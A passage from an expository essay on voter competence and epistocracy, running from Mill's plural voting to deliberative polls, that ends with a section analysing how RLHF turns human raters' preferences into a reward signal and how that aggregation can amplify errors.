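Bartels and Christopher Achen went further and argued that voters punish presidents for things no president controls. Their best-known example is a series of shark attacks that killed four people off New Jersey in July 1916. Tourists fled, leaving three quarters of the rooms empty at some resorts. Achen and Bartels estimated that Woodrow Wilson, who ran for re-election that November, lost about 3 percentage points in the beach counties and as much as 10 per cent of his expected vote in towns where the attacks had happened. They also found that the president's party lost votes in states that had suffered droughts or unusually wet weather.

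In 2018, Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall re-examined the shark attacks. They compared every fatal shark attack in American history with county results in presidential elections from 1872 to 2012, and found little sign that the attacks hurt the president's party. They also reanalysed the New Jersey data. The effect in the beach counties became smaller and less certain when they made other reasonable choices about matters such as which counties to compare, and the effect in the towns shrank when they corrected for changes in town borders. When they ran the same kind of analysis on states and years with no shark attacks, they found apparent effects often enough that the New Jersey result could easily have been chance.

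Achen and Bartels replied that 1916 was unusual. Most attacks kill one person and don't empty the hotels along a coast, so they would not expect an average over all attacks to show much. This is a fair objection to the national comparison, but it doesn't resolve the doubts about New Jersey, where the evidence comes from a handful of counties in one election. The shark attacks are therefore weak evidence both for and against the claim that voters behave irrationally, since one episode could not establish either.

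Experiments give better evidence, because the researchers know exactly what each participant was responsible for. Gregory Huber, Seth Hill and Gabriel Lenz had people play a game in which an "incumbent" paid them varying amounts and they decided whether to keep or replace him. Participants gave too much weight to recent payments, particularly when someone encouraged them to, and were also influenced by the result of an unrelated lottery. According to Political Wire's *Study Finds Voters Can't Accurately Assess Politicians* (2012), they made these mistakes even though they had the information to avoid them and a financial reason to do so. A game with small payments is very different from an election, but its participants had an easier task than voters do.

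When voters blame governments for bad luck, elections become less useful for correcting mistakes. Suppose that, in the model of Anderson's argument, droughts and other accidents raise the chance of replacing a worse policy from 50 to 70 per cent, and the chance of replacing a better one from 10 to 30 per cent. The better policy is then in force 70 per cent of the time instead of 83, which is still better than chance.

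Some apparent mistakes of this kind may be sensible. A president isn't responsible for a flood, but voters may reasonably judge how well he organised the relief. Good presidents would then lose fewer votes after a flood or drought than bad ones, and researchers who saw only the average loss could mistake it for voters punishing presidents for events outside their control.

### Whether the informed estimate is the right standard

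The informed-vote method assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics differ only in what they know. But people who follow politics closely may also be more ambitious, more trusting or more attached to equality than those who don't, and surveys measure these traits badly or not at all. If these traits affect how people vote, the method will wrongly attribute their effect to knowledge.

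Douglas Pierce tested this in 2015 with data from the elections of 1992 to 2008. He first replaced political knowledge in the model with the number of adults in each person's household who were eligible for the survey, which should hardly matter. In three of the five elections, this number also improved the model's fit by a statistically significant amount. He then made people in the model more or less egalitarian or authoritarian, and left their knowledge as it was. In nine of 12 comparisons, the margin of error around the resulting predictions overlapped with the margin around the predictions for informed voters. The overlap makes it unsafe to attribute the whole difference to knowledge, though it doesn't prove that values cause the difference, and becoming informed might itself change a person's values.

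Scholars also disagree about what knowledge tests measure. Arthur Lupia, who defends voters' use of shortcuts, objects that the questions reflect what academics and journalists find important, and that a citizen gains little from knowing the name of the Chief Justice. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that the questions work like a medical test. Knowing the Chief Justice's name can show that someone follows politics even though it is no use in the polling booth, just as a symptom can show that someone is ill without causing the illness. This is a good defence of using the tests to compare people who follow politics with people who don't, but a weaker defence of using them to define "fully informed". In Ahlstrom-Vij's study of the referendum, being fully informed meant answering four true-or-false questions correctly, which is much less than Harsanyi's standard of knowing every relevant fact.

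Knowledge may also make people more stubborn. The political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge found that people who know more about politics are better at arguing against evidence they dislike, so they may be more likely to keep a false belief. Ahlstrom-Vij answers that refusing to listen can protect people when much of what they hear is false. That is true if their existing beliefs are mostly right, but refusing to listen would only have kept the Democrats who misremembered inflation under Reagan from correcting their mistake.

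Informing people may not give them clearer preferences. In *Informed or Overwhelmed?*, Panish (2025) separated political information from cognitive ability, which earlier researchers had usually combined. Among people with low cognitive ability, those who consumed more political information gave less stable and less consistent answers, especially on technical issues. Panish suggests that the extra information may overwhelm them. If so, a statistical model that raises everyone's knowledge to the maximum describes a change that real instruction could not bring about. Some researchers now test the effects of information by giving it to people before they vote. *Does Informing Potential Voters Make for a More Informed Vote Choice?*, a conference paper from April 2026, tested whether several ways of doing this raised turnout and correct voting in New Jersey's 2025 election for governor. Deliberative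 Polls, which give a random sample of citizens balanced information and time to discuss it, also let researchers observe how people respond to information instead of predicting it statistically.

If all voters became informed at once, politicians would change what they offer. Sekhon says he can estimate how one voter would have voted with more information, but not who would have won if everyone had been well informed, because the candidates, parties and news would all have been different. *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?* develops this point with formal models in which politicians respond to what voters know. In these models, better-informed voters sometimes get better government and sometimes worse. For instance, if voters can see a politician's decisions but not the reasons for them, he may choose what looks competent over what would serve them best.

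Even an accurate estimate of the informed vote would not show what is in a voter's interest. Althaus's *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* quotes the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, who defines people's interests as what they would prefer with perfect information, including what they would know after living with the results of each choice. No survey respondent has that knowledge. The best-informed respondents know only most of what is generally known at the time, and they can all be wrong about the same thing. A researcher who used the people who followed the news most closely in 1964 as the standard would have treated ignorance of the mistaken official account of the Gulf of Tonkin incident as a source of error.

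The method can also miss mistakes that well-informed voters make. Suppose informed and uninformed labourers both vote for a tax on machinery, and it leaves them all poorer ten years later. The method would estimate no error, because more knowledge would not have changed anyone's vote. If the informed labourers had opposed the tax because they expected to become employers, the method would estimate a large error among the uninformed, who might have voted in their own interest.

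## Giving better-informed judgment more weight

Mill had no surveys with which to estimate an informed vote, but he was sure that educated people judged public questions better on average, and he proposed to give them more votes. He published a scheme in February 1859 in a pamphlet, *Thoughts on Parliamentary Reform*, which *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume XIX* (1977) reprints. Everyone who could read, write and do simple sums would have at least one vote, and the number would rise with the education that a person's work required:

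| Voter | Votes |
|---|---|
| Unskilled labourer | 1 |
| Skilled labourer | 2 |
| Foreman or superintendent | perhaps 3 |
| Farmer, manufacturer or trader | 3 or 4 |
| Lawyer, doctor, clergyman, writer, artist or public official | 5 or 6 |
| University graduate or elected member of a learned society | at least as many as a lawyer |

Anyone else could take a voluntary exam and earn any number of votes up to the maximum. Income, taxes and the quality of a person's house would earn no votes.

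Democrats argued that people have an equal interest in being well governed, and so an equal claim to control their own government. Mill answered that a vote also controls other people's government, and that nobody has a right to power over others. He thought universal suffrage and plural voting needed each other. Extra votes would create "an oligarchy within an oligarchy" while only a small class could vote, but once everyone could vote, the uneducated would always outvote the educated unless the educated had extra votes.

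Two years later, in *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill kept the principle but dropped the scale. He would have preferred to test education directly, but the country had no national school system or trustworthy general examinations, so he used occupation instead. He assumed, for example, that bankers and merchants were usually cleverer than tradesmen, since their business was bigger and harder to run. Such people might get "two or more votes" after doing the work successfully for perhaps three years, so that nobody could take up an occupation in name only to get the votes. Graduates and members of the learned professions would not have to wait. Mill now called it absolutely necessary that the poorest person be able to earn extra votes by examination. He still rejected property as a test, except as a temporary makeshift, because getting rich depends more on luck than on merit.

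Mill also held that the people with extra votes, or the class to which most of them belonged, must not be able to outvote everyone else, because they could then pass laws for their own benefit. If a share *s* of the voters have *k* votes each and the rest have one, this limit requires *k* < (1 − *s*)/*s*. Six votes each are acceptable only if fewer than one voter in seven has them. If 40 per cent of voters were graduates, giving them even two votes each would let them outvote everyone else.

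Scholars dispute whether Mill meant plural voting to last. Amy Gutmann, David Brink and several others think he meant it as a temporary measure to ease the move to universal suffrage. In *The Place of Plural Voting in Mill's Conception of Representative Government* (2015), Dale Miller argues instead that Mill wanted it to accompany universal suffrage indefinitely. Cerovac agrees in *Plural Voting and J. S. Mill's Account of Democratic Legitimacy* (2016), citing Mill's statement that he did not propose plural voting as an inherently undesirable measure to be tolerated for a time.

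Mill's 1861 text supports them. He said he would favour plural voting even if he were certain that proportional representation would make equal votes safe. He thought that a constitution teaches people what to respect, and that declaring ignorance entitled to as much power as knowledge does harm. He seems to have become less sure later. Turner notes that Mill conceded in the *Autobiography* that plural voting might be unnecessary where everyone had an adequate education. Dale Miller thinks these doubts began only several years after 1861.

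### The best weights when everyone shares an interest

Mill wanted each opinion to count for what it was worth. Mathematicians can say exactly what that is if one option is correct for everyone, voters make their errors independently, and we know how competent each voter is. In 1982 Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush proved that the most reliable rule is then a weighted majority vote, in which a voter with a competence of *p* has a weight of

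log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) describes this weight as the logarithm of the odds that the voter is right. Suppose the two options seem equally likely to be correct, and someone with a competence of 0.9 votes for the first. The odds on that option are now 9 to 1. A vote for the second option from someone with a competence of 0.6 divides those odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, leaving 6 to 1. Another such vote reduces them to 4 to 1. Each independent vote multiplies or divides the odds, so the logarithms add up, and the option with the larger total is more likely to be correct.

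With natural logarithms, the voter with a competence of 0.9 has a weight of 2.20 and the other two, with a competence of 0.6, have 0.41 each, so she wins even if they both disagree with her. A weighted vote among the three is right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for a simple majority. Six voters with a competence of 0.6 would have to oppose her to outweigh her.

Someone who does only as well as a coin toss gets a weight of zero, and someone who does worse gets a negative weight, so his vote should count for the option he opposes. The formula therefore doesn't support Mill's rule that everyone should have at least one vote, which Mill defended on other grounds.

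The formula also shows what differences in competence would justify Mill's scale. If an unskilled labourer's competence is 0.55, a lawyer deserves six times his weight only if hers is about 0.77. If his is 0.51, she needs only 0.56. Small differences near one half can therefore justify very unequal votes, but they are hard to measure, because we would need a long record of voters' judgments on political questions to which we knew the right answers.

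Wrong weights can be worse than equal ones. If the supposed expert in the group of three has a competence of 0.6, like the others, the group is right 60 per cent of the time when she decides alone and 65 per cent when everyone has an equal vote. Nitzan and Paroush's proof does not cover estimated competences or errors that voters share. For example, extra votes for the economists of 2007 would have given more weight to people who had all read the same misleading figures.

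### Why the weights fail when interests conflict

Suppose now that option A would serve 60 per cent of voters and option B the other 40 per cent. Those in the majority have a competence of 0.60 and those in the minority have a competence of 0.64, so the minority is slightly better at recognising its own interests. With one vote each, A's expected share is

0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.504.

A wins in a large enough electorate. If members of the minority get two votes each because they are better informed, there are 1.4 votes for every voter, and A's share falls to

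(0.6 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.36)/1.4 = 0.463.

B now wins, even though the extra votes went to the people who were more likely to vote correctly. They were better judges of their own interests, which is different from judging the majority's. More moderate weights do not help much. The logarithmic formula would give each minority member 1.42 times the weight of a majority member, and A would still lose with 48.3 per cent. Any weight above about 1.07 votes per minority member reverses the result. Under Miller's condition, the minority's better information already counted against the majority, and weighting the votes counts it again.

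Giving informed people extra votes can help if they make up the same share of each side. Suppose option A serves 60 per cent of voters, and a fifth of the voters on each side know which option serves them while the rest guess. A gets 52 per cent of the vote when everyone has one vote, and 53.3 per cent when informed voters have two. Weighting votes by knowledge is therefore dangerous mainly when people with one interest are better informed than people with another, as in Mill's England, where employers were better educated than labourers.

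Mill could reply that people should vote for the common good, not their own interests. If everybody does, there is one correct answer again and the formula applies. But he expected most members of Parliament to follow the interests of their class, and he gave no reason to think that educated voters would behave much better. He conceded this himself by limiting their extra votes.

### Modern epistocracy

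Rule by the more knowledgeable is now usually called epistocracy. According to *Is Epistocracy Irrational?* (Gibbons 2022), its supporters argue that ignorant voters can inadvertently vote against their own interests, and that politicians who cater to them can do harm by giving them what they ask for. Jason Brennan, whose *Against Democracy* (2016) is the best-known defence of epistocracy, considers several ways of reducing this harm. The simplest is to require people to pass an exam before they can vote.

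Another of his proposals lets everyone vote but changes how officials count the votes. Each person would state a political preference, give some demographic information and take a short test of basic political facts. A statistical model would then estimate how the same population would have voted if everyone had got full marks, and that estimate would decide the result. Brennan has called this "government by simulated oracle" and, in the subtitle of *In defense of epistocracy* (2022), "enlightened preference voting". Bartels and Althaus used the same method of estimation to study elections.

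This model is attractive because it would not give poor people's votes less weight when fewer of them pass a test. It would estimate how informed poor people vote and apply the result to all poor people. If its demographic categories separate people whose interests differ, it could even repair the harm done by unequal information. Suppose A would serve 60 per cent of voters and B the other 40 per cent, but only 4 per cent of A's side are informed, compared with 20 per cent of B's. If everyone else guesses, A gets about 47 per cent in an ordinary vote and loses. If the survey records occupation or some other trait that separates the two sides, the model will predict that everyone on A's side would vote for A if informed, and A will win with 60 per cent.

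But if the survey records no such trait, the model can use only the views of informed people as a whole, 77 per cent of whom are on B's side. The model therefore gives A just 23 per cent, which turns B's narrow, mistaken win into a landslide.

### Expertise and authority

Estlund's question to would-be rulers, "what makes you boss?", applies to all these schemes. In *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), where he develops his answer to Mill, he grants that some citizens are wiser than others, that the wise would act on what they know, and that a better-educated population would tend to govern itself better. He denies only that we may therefore give educated people more votes. His reason is again that a claim to authority must be acceptable to reasonable people, even mistaken ones.

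Estlund argues that a citizen could reasonably object that the educated may have other features that damage their judgment and cancel the benefit of their education. In many societies they have been disproportionately white, rich or male. One could try to correct for this by giving extra votes only to a sample of the educated that matched the population in race, class and sex. A doubter could then raise religion, then racism or other prejudices that no census measures, and finally the possibility of a harmful trait that nobody has thought of. Estlund's deliberately odd example is sexual frustration, which might be more common among the educated and make them govern like puritans. He thinks that, given the history of privileged voters, such doubts are not crazy enough to dismiss.

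Critics object that this sets the standard too high, because a reasonable person might have suspicions that would rule out almost any form of government. Estlund accepts that his argument also rules out giving more weight to victims of injustice on the ground that they understand injustice better, since suffering might distort their judgment in other ways. He does not claim to have justified equal votes, and he is not sure he would want to defend them in every case.

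Brennan answers the question about bosses differently. Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* quotes him as agreeing that expertise is not "sufficient reason for one person to hold power over others". In his view, incompetence disqualifies people from holding such power. A defendant can complain if the jury slept through the evidence, even though nobody else had a right to sit on that jury, and Brennan thinks citizens have a similar complaint against voters who know nothing. This is a good answer to the charge that he confuses experts with bosses. But a sleeping jury is replaced by another chosen in the same way, whereas excluding ignorant voters leaves all the power with the remaining voters. Those excluded can still ask why the others should rule them.

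### Whether the informed vote better

In *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, Ingham and Wiens think Estlund understated his own objection. They accept that knowledge makes a person more likely to vote correctly, but say it doesn't follow that informed people are more likely to do so than uninformed people. They compare knowledge to statins, which reduce the risk of heart disease. People who take statins may still have more heart disease than people who don't, because they were at greater risk to begin with.

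Suppose that education adds 10 percentage points to anyone's chance of voting correctly, and that without it rich people would be right 50 per cent of the time and everyone else 65 per cent. If only the rich are educated, the educated are right less often than the uneducated, 60 per cent of the time compared with 65. To know whether this happens, we have to know why some people become informed and others do not. Ingham and Wiens suggest that some learn about politics to impress affluent friends, and that others enjoy collecting facts that confirm their prejudices. Either motive could also affect how they vote in other ways. Brennan's simulated vote can correct for race, sex and income, but not for motives that the survey does not measure.

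This is a strong reply to anyone who argues directly from test scores to voting power. Ingham and Wiens conclude that there is no reason to expect an epistocracy to decide better. They don't claim that uninformed people are better voters, and their argument doesn't show it. Their conclusion may be slightly too sceptical, since on some questions, such as whether crime is rising, researchers can check people's beliefs and see how correcting them changes their views. But this doesn't show how people who already have the information compare with those who don't.

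The objection does not apply to every expert. Engineers differ from other people in income and sex, but these differences probably have little effect on which of two bridge designs they think will stand up. If an engineer owns shares in one of the firms, a committee can exclude her. But in politics, people's class and loyalties affect their judgment on almost everything, and a committee can't exclude everyone with an interest in the tax system.

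Whoever writes the test could also bias it, deliberately or not. In the American South, officials used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting until the Voting Rights Act of 1965 banned them. Even a test written in good faith could favor people who share the examiners' outlook, because they will find it easier to guess which facts the examiners consider important. Brennan admits that people would abuse his system, as they abuse every other, and has suggested letting a panel of citizens chosen by lot pick the questions. That would make it harder for a government to rig the test, but the party in power would still have a reason to interfere with the panel or with the statistical model, which few voters could check.

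Even an honest test might measure the wrong thing. A cleaner who cannot name the Chief Justice may know exactly what a change in the law on shift work would do to her week, while a barrister who gets full marks may have no idea. Examiners need questions with the same right answer for everybody, but people's interests differ. General knowledge still helps the cleaner, because she also has to find out which party supports the change. But her competence varies from question to question, so the same number of votes cannot be right for both shift work law and currency law. Mill said that educated members of Parliament misjudged strikes, yet his scale would have given their class more votes on strikes too.

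### Informing voters instead

If informed people differ from everyone else because of how they came to be informed, an alternative is to choose people at random and inform them. The philosopher Claudio López-Guerra has proposed doing this through an "enfranchisement lottery". Before each election, a lottery would pick a random sample of citizens, and only they could vote, after taking part in exercises meant to make them more competent. Ingham and Wiens argue that this version avoids their objection if everyone in the sample takes part, because the voters then differ from the public only in what they have learnt. Brennan's version adds a test at the end and removes those who fail, which brings the original problem back.

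The lottery would still take the vote away from nearly everyone, and with it the protection that Bentham and Mill valued. Deliberative Polls use the same idea but let everyone keep the vote. The political scientist James Fishkin devised them in 1988 to find out what the public would think if it had a good opportunity to consider an issue. Researchers survey a random sample and invite its members to spend a few days together. Participants receive briefing papers that people on different sides have checked for balance, discuss them in small groups with trained moderators, and question competing experts. They then answer the survey again in private.

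Fishkin and his colleagues ran one of the best-designed examples, America in One Room, near Dallas in September 2019. More than 500 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. A control group of more than 800 people answered the same questions before and after the weekend without attending, so the researchers could separate its effects from those of the news. Among Republicans who attended, support for making undocumented immigrants leave the country before applying to live there legally fell from 79 to 40 per cent. Among Democrats who attended, support for giving every newborn a government savings bond fell from 62 to 21 per cent. About a year later, participants still differed from the control group in how they said they had voted.

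These changes are much larger than Bartels and Althaus estimated, and they were observed rather than predicted, but they don't show that the new opinions were correct. Participants may have learnt relevant facts, or they may have become more moderate because they were sitting next to polite strangers who disagreed with them. The control group can't separate these effects, because its members neither received the papers nor met the other participants.

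Discussion makes votes less independent, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it should make people more competent in most cases because each has more information. The encyclopedia also warns that groups can share misleading evidence or follow a bad leader. In a Deliberative Poll, an error in the briefing papers would mislead everyone in the room.

Random selection does deal with unequal information. Suppose again that A would serve 60 per cent of the public and B 40 per cent, and that a weekend's work gives everyone in the sample a competence of 0.8, whichever option would serve them. A's expected share of the vote is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56 per cent. A sample of 501 people would choose A more than 99 per cent of the time. A sample of 99 would choose it nearly 90 per cent of the time, so a small panel can choose wrongly by chance, even when its members have learnt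 a great deal.

Citizens' assemblies are usually small groups that meet at length and make recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a chair spent five weekends on abortion in 2016 and 2017, and 64 per cent of its members voted to allow it without restriction as to reasons, at least early in pregnancy. In a referendum in May 2018, 66 per cent of voters supported removing the constitutional ban. In France, about three quarters of a convention of 184 citizens supported some form of assisted dying in April 2023. In May 2025 the National Assembly voted 305 to 199 at first reading for a bill to allow it. Polls had already found large majorities of the French public in favour, so the convention did not show that information had changed the public's mind.

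Because these assemblies only gave advice, they did not have to justify having authority over other citizens, who could read their reasons and still vote against their recommendations. In March 2024, for example, Irish voters rejected two constitutional amendments, on the family and on care, with 68 and 74 per cent voting against. Another citizens' assembly had recommended changes on both subjects, but the government had altered the wording. Some voters may have objected to the new wording. Others may have disagreed with the assembly, either because they knew less about the question than its members did or because they knew something about their own families that the members did not.

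## How raters' choices become an AI reward signal

Companies that build AI chatbots also collect judgments from small groups of people. Unlike the advice of a citizens' assembly, these judgments directly change how a chatbot answers all its users.

Every chatbot contains a language model, a program that has learnt from a huge amount of text to predict which words come next. At first, the model can only continue a text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a model that was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about a gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Developers must train such a model further to turn it into an assistant, and one of their main methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

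OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described what became the standard version in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). It has three steps:

1. People write good answers to sample prompts (a prompt is whatever a user types), and the developers train the language model to imitate them.
2. The model produces several answers to the same prompt, and people known as raters say which they prefer. The developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to these choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number.
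3. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the contractors made at least about 200,000 comparisons. They did not have to rate the answers that the reward model scored in the third step.

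To get from choices to scores, developers usually rely on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the rewards of two answers, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B)).

It follows that A's lead is the logarithm of the odds in its favour:

*r*(A) − *r*(B) = ln(P / (1 − P)).

If raters choose A over B three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1, and A's score should exceed B's by ln 3, or about 1.1. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it until its scores make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

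The reward model only approximates what people want, so training a language model on the reward alone would be risky. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for departing from the original model, which the first step produced. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, write the usual aim as maximising the average reward minus *τ* times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. A larger *τ* keeps the trained model closer to the original.

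Suppose training moves a little probability from answer B to answer A. This gains *r*(A) − *r*(B) in reward for each unit moved, and it costs *τ* times the amount by which the logarithm of the odds has already risen. Training has gone as far as it should when the gain and the cost are equal, which gives

new odds of A against B = original odds × e^((*r*(A) − *r*(B))/*τ*).

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) describes the shared goal of RLHF-style methods as combining pairwise choices into a single reward and then using that reward to tilt the original model's probabilities.

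### How much of the reward still comes from people

When ChatGPT came out, RLHF attracted most of the interest in this kind of training. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert calls it one part of a longer process. Developers first train a model on sample answers, then on preferences, and they also reward it for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. RLHF is the main method for training on preferences, which he says mostly affects style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

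Developers also get preferences from AI models, which compare answers or grade them against a rubric, a list of criteria written for the particular prompt. Human comparisons matter most where nobody can write a program to check the answer. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the total reward comes from human comparisons because, as Lambert notes, large technology companies often keep their leading research hidden.

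The problem of combining judgments remains when AI graders replace people. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) reports that AI judges make random errors that produce circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Some developers have a model judge answers by written principles, and *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* treats principles such as helpfulness as the voters whose preferences the reward has to combine. Any bias in an AI grader may also affect all its judgments, so a thousand of them are more like a thousand votes by one person than votes by a thousand people.

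### How training enlarges a small majority

Suppose a prompt has two likely answers, one correct and one that is wrong but more pleasing. Of the raters, 20 per cent can check the facts and choose the correct answer. The other 80 per cent can't, and each chooses the pleasing answer with probability 0.65. The wrong answer then gets

0.8 × 0.65 = 52 per cent

of the choices, and its reward lead is ln(0.52/0.48) = 0.08. If the original model was equally likely to give either answer and the penalty has a weight of 0.05, the odds after training are e^(0.08/0.05), or about 5 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer. A model that was wrong half the time is now wrong 83 per cent of the time.

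The result depends heavily on the weight of the penalty:

| Weight of the penalty | Odds for the wrong answer | How often the model gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 to 1 | 52% |
| 0.2 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.05 | 5 to 1 | 83% |
| 0.02 | 55 to 1 | 98% |

With a weight of 1, the model gives each answer as often as raters chose it. As the weight approaches zero, training becomes more like an election, and the model nearly always gives the majority's answer, even if only 52 per cent of raters chose it. Liu and colleagues say the weight is typically small in practice. These results assume that the reward model fits the raters' choices exactly and that training fully reaches its goal, but real training only approximates both conditions.

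A better original model helps, but may not help enough. If it gave the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, the same training would raise its error rate to about 36 per cent.

If 25 per cent of raters could check the facts and 65 per cent of the rest chose wrongly, the wrong answer would get 48.75 per cent of the choices. A model that started out equally likely to give either answer would, after training, favour the correct one by about 2.7 to 1. The correct answer would get most of the choices once more than about 23 per cent of raters could check. An election would need the same share of informed voters if 65 per cent of the uninformed chose wrongly.

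### What the reward does with disagreement

With only two answers, the one that most raters prefer gets the higher reward. With three or more, the rewards cannot always match every majority preference. Liu and colleagues give an example that goes back to Condorcet. A third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of rewards can match all three majorities, because A's reward would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

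Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, a reward can give the higher score to the majority's choice in every pair exactly when the majorities contain no cycle. If we pick at random how raters divide among the six possible rankings of three answers, the chance of a cycle is about 6 per cent. As the number of answers grows, a cycle somewhere among them becomes almost certain, even with only three raters.

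That last result assumes that raters draw their rankings at random from a model in which no answer is overwhelmingly better than the rest. Real raters' rankings may be less random, especially when an answer is plainly nonsense. A cycle among bad answers also does little harm if everyone prefers some other answer to all of them.

Even when there is no cycle, the fitted reward may not match the majority's preference. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the fitted reward ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the others. Their proof assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

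*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the difference with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, but across all the pairwise comparisons red has 7 wins, blue has 6 and green has 2. The reward would therefore favour red, although it would favour blue if green were not an option.

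So the reward's ranking of two answers can depend on which other answers the developers included. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that adding near-copies of an answer can change the winner. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters could also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the three people who prefer blue claimed to like green better than red, blue would win with 6, against 5 for green and 4 for red.

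It can be right not to follow the majority. If each person gets two units of happiness from their first choice, one from their second and none from their third, red produces 7 units and blue 6, so a Benthamite would prefer red. But rankings don't show whether the steps between choices are equal. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so RLHF teaches the chatbot to mention it less. This slightly benefits most users and badly hurts a few, which is the same problem of unequal stakes that Bentham's majority faced. They prove that no method that uses only which answers people preferred can always find the answer with the highest average benefit, because slight and strong preferences are recorded in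 the same way.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, try to explain why RLHF works well in practice although it seems to break many voting principles. They argue that developers usually have only one person judge each pair of answers. If every pair has exactly one judgment, the fitted reward follows the majority. It gives the top score to any answer that won all its comparisons, and if the judgments form a consistent ranking, it reproduces that ranking.

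The theorem is correct about the recorded choices, but a "majority" of one rater is weak evidence of what most people would choose. In the example of the pleasing answer, a randomly chosen rater would pick the wrong answer 52 per cent of the time. It also matters that each pair has only one judgment. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) found that RLHF can contradict the majority even when raters compare all pairs equally often. According to *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences*, adding the penalty for departing from the original model doesn't fix the standard method.

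When several raters judge each pair of answers, Xiao and colleagues propose recording only the majority's choice before fitting the reward. The reward then ranks answers by how many others they beat, which always matches the majority's preferences when those form a ranking. But this could make a shared error worse. In the two-answer example, the data would look as if every rater had chosen the wrong answer, and would no longer limit its lead in reward to 0.08.

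How well a reward fits raters' choices also depends on which answers the reward model can tell apart. The model first converts each answer into a list of numbers, called a representation, and then scores the representation. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which the three answers in Condorcet's cycle differ in two features. If the representation keeps only the first feature, A and C have the same representation and must get the same score, although two thirds of raters prefer C. If it keeps both features, the model can tell all three answers apart, but no scores can fit the whole cycle. A would have to score ln 2 higher than B, B ln 2 higher than C, and C ln 2 higher than A. These differences add up to about 2.1, but score differences around a cycle must add up to zero.

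A richer representation therefore loses less information but exposes more disagreements that no reward can fit. Dong and colleagues measured both effects on artificial data and on people's preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. As the representation became more detailed, the loss from missing information fell and the loss from disagreements rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Jokes and sushi are matters of taste, so people who disagree about them need not be mistaken. The result concerns how accurately a reward can reproduce people's choices, and a reward that reproduced them perfectly would still give a higher score to the pleasing wrong answer.

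### How raters differ from voters

Unlike a voter, who usually has to live with the result, a rater mostly judges on behalf of someone else. OpenAI told its contractors to infer what the person who wrote the prompt wanted, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that the contractors could get this wrong. A rater who compares two answers about someone else's rash lacks the advantage of Bentham's hungry man, and also has less reason to find out which answer is right. Some developers ask their own users for feedback, which restores part of the advantage, but a user who likes an answer may not know for weeks whether it was good advice.

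Raters may also be answering different questions, like the electorate in Wolff's example. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a public set of comparisons in which half the choices were about which answer was more helpful and honest, and half about which was less harmful. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model fitted only to the helpfulness choices scored the harmful answer above a safe one on 52 per cent of these prompts, compared with 4 per cent for a model fitted only to the harmlessness choices and 25 per cent for one fitted to both. The combined model's result is less perverse than Wolff's because it falls between the other two, but the model had no information about which question each rater had answered. When the researchers instead estimated a range of scores for each answer and marked down answers whose range extended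 to low scores, the best version scored the harmful answer higher on 13 per cent of the prompts, with only a small loss of accuracy about helpfulness.

Developers don't owe anyone a job as a rater. OpenAI gave its applicants a screening test and selected those who did well. Screening voters this way would create an epistocracy, but a rejected applicant loses some paid work and keeps her say in how she is governed, so Mill's objections to denying someone a vote don't seem to apply.

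The usual arguments for equal votes therefore don't show that raters should count equally. They usually don't, because RLHF weights choices rather than people, so someone who does ten times as much rating has roughly ten times as much influence. A practical defence of equal weight is that developers may not know who judges best, and wrong weights can be worse than equal ones. If they do know, the case for unequal weights is strong on factual questions. Giving double weight to the 20 per cent who can check the facts would cut the wrong answer's share from 52 to 43 per cent, and training would then favour the correct answer by more than 200 to 1.

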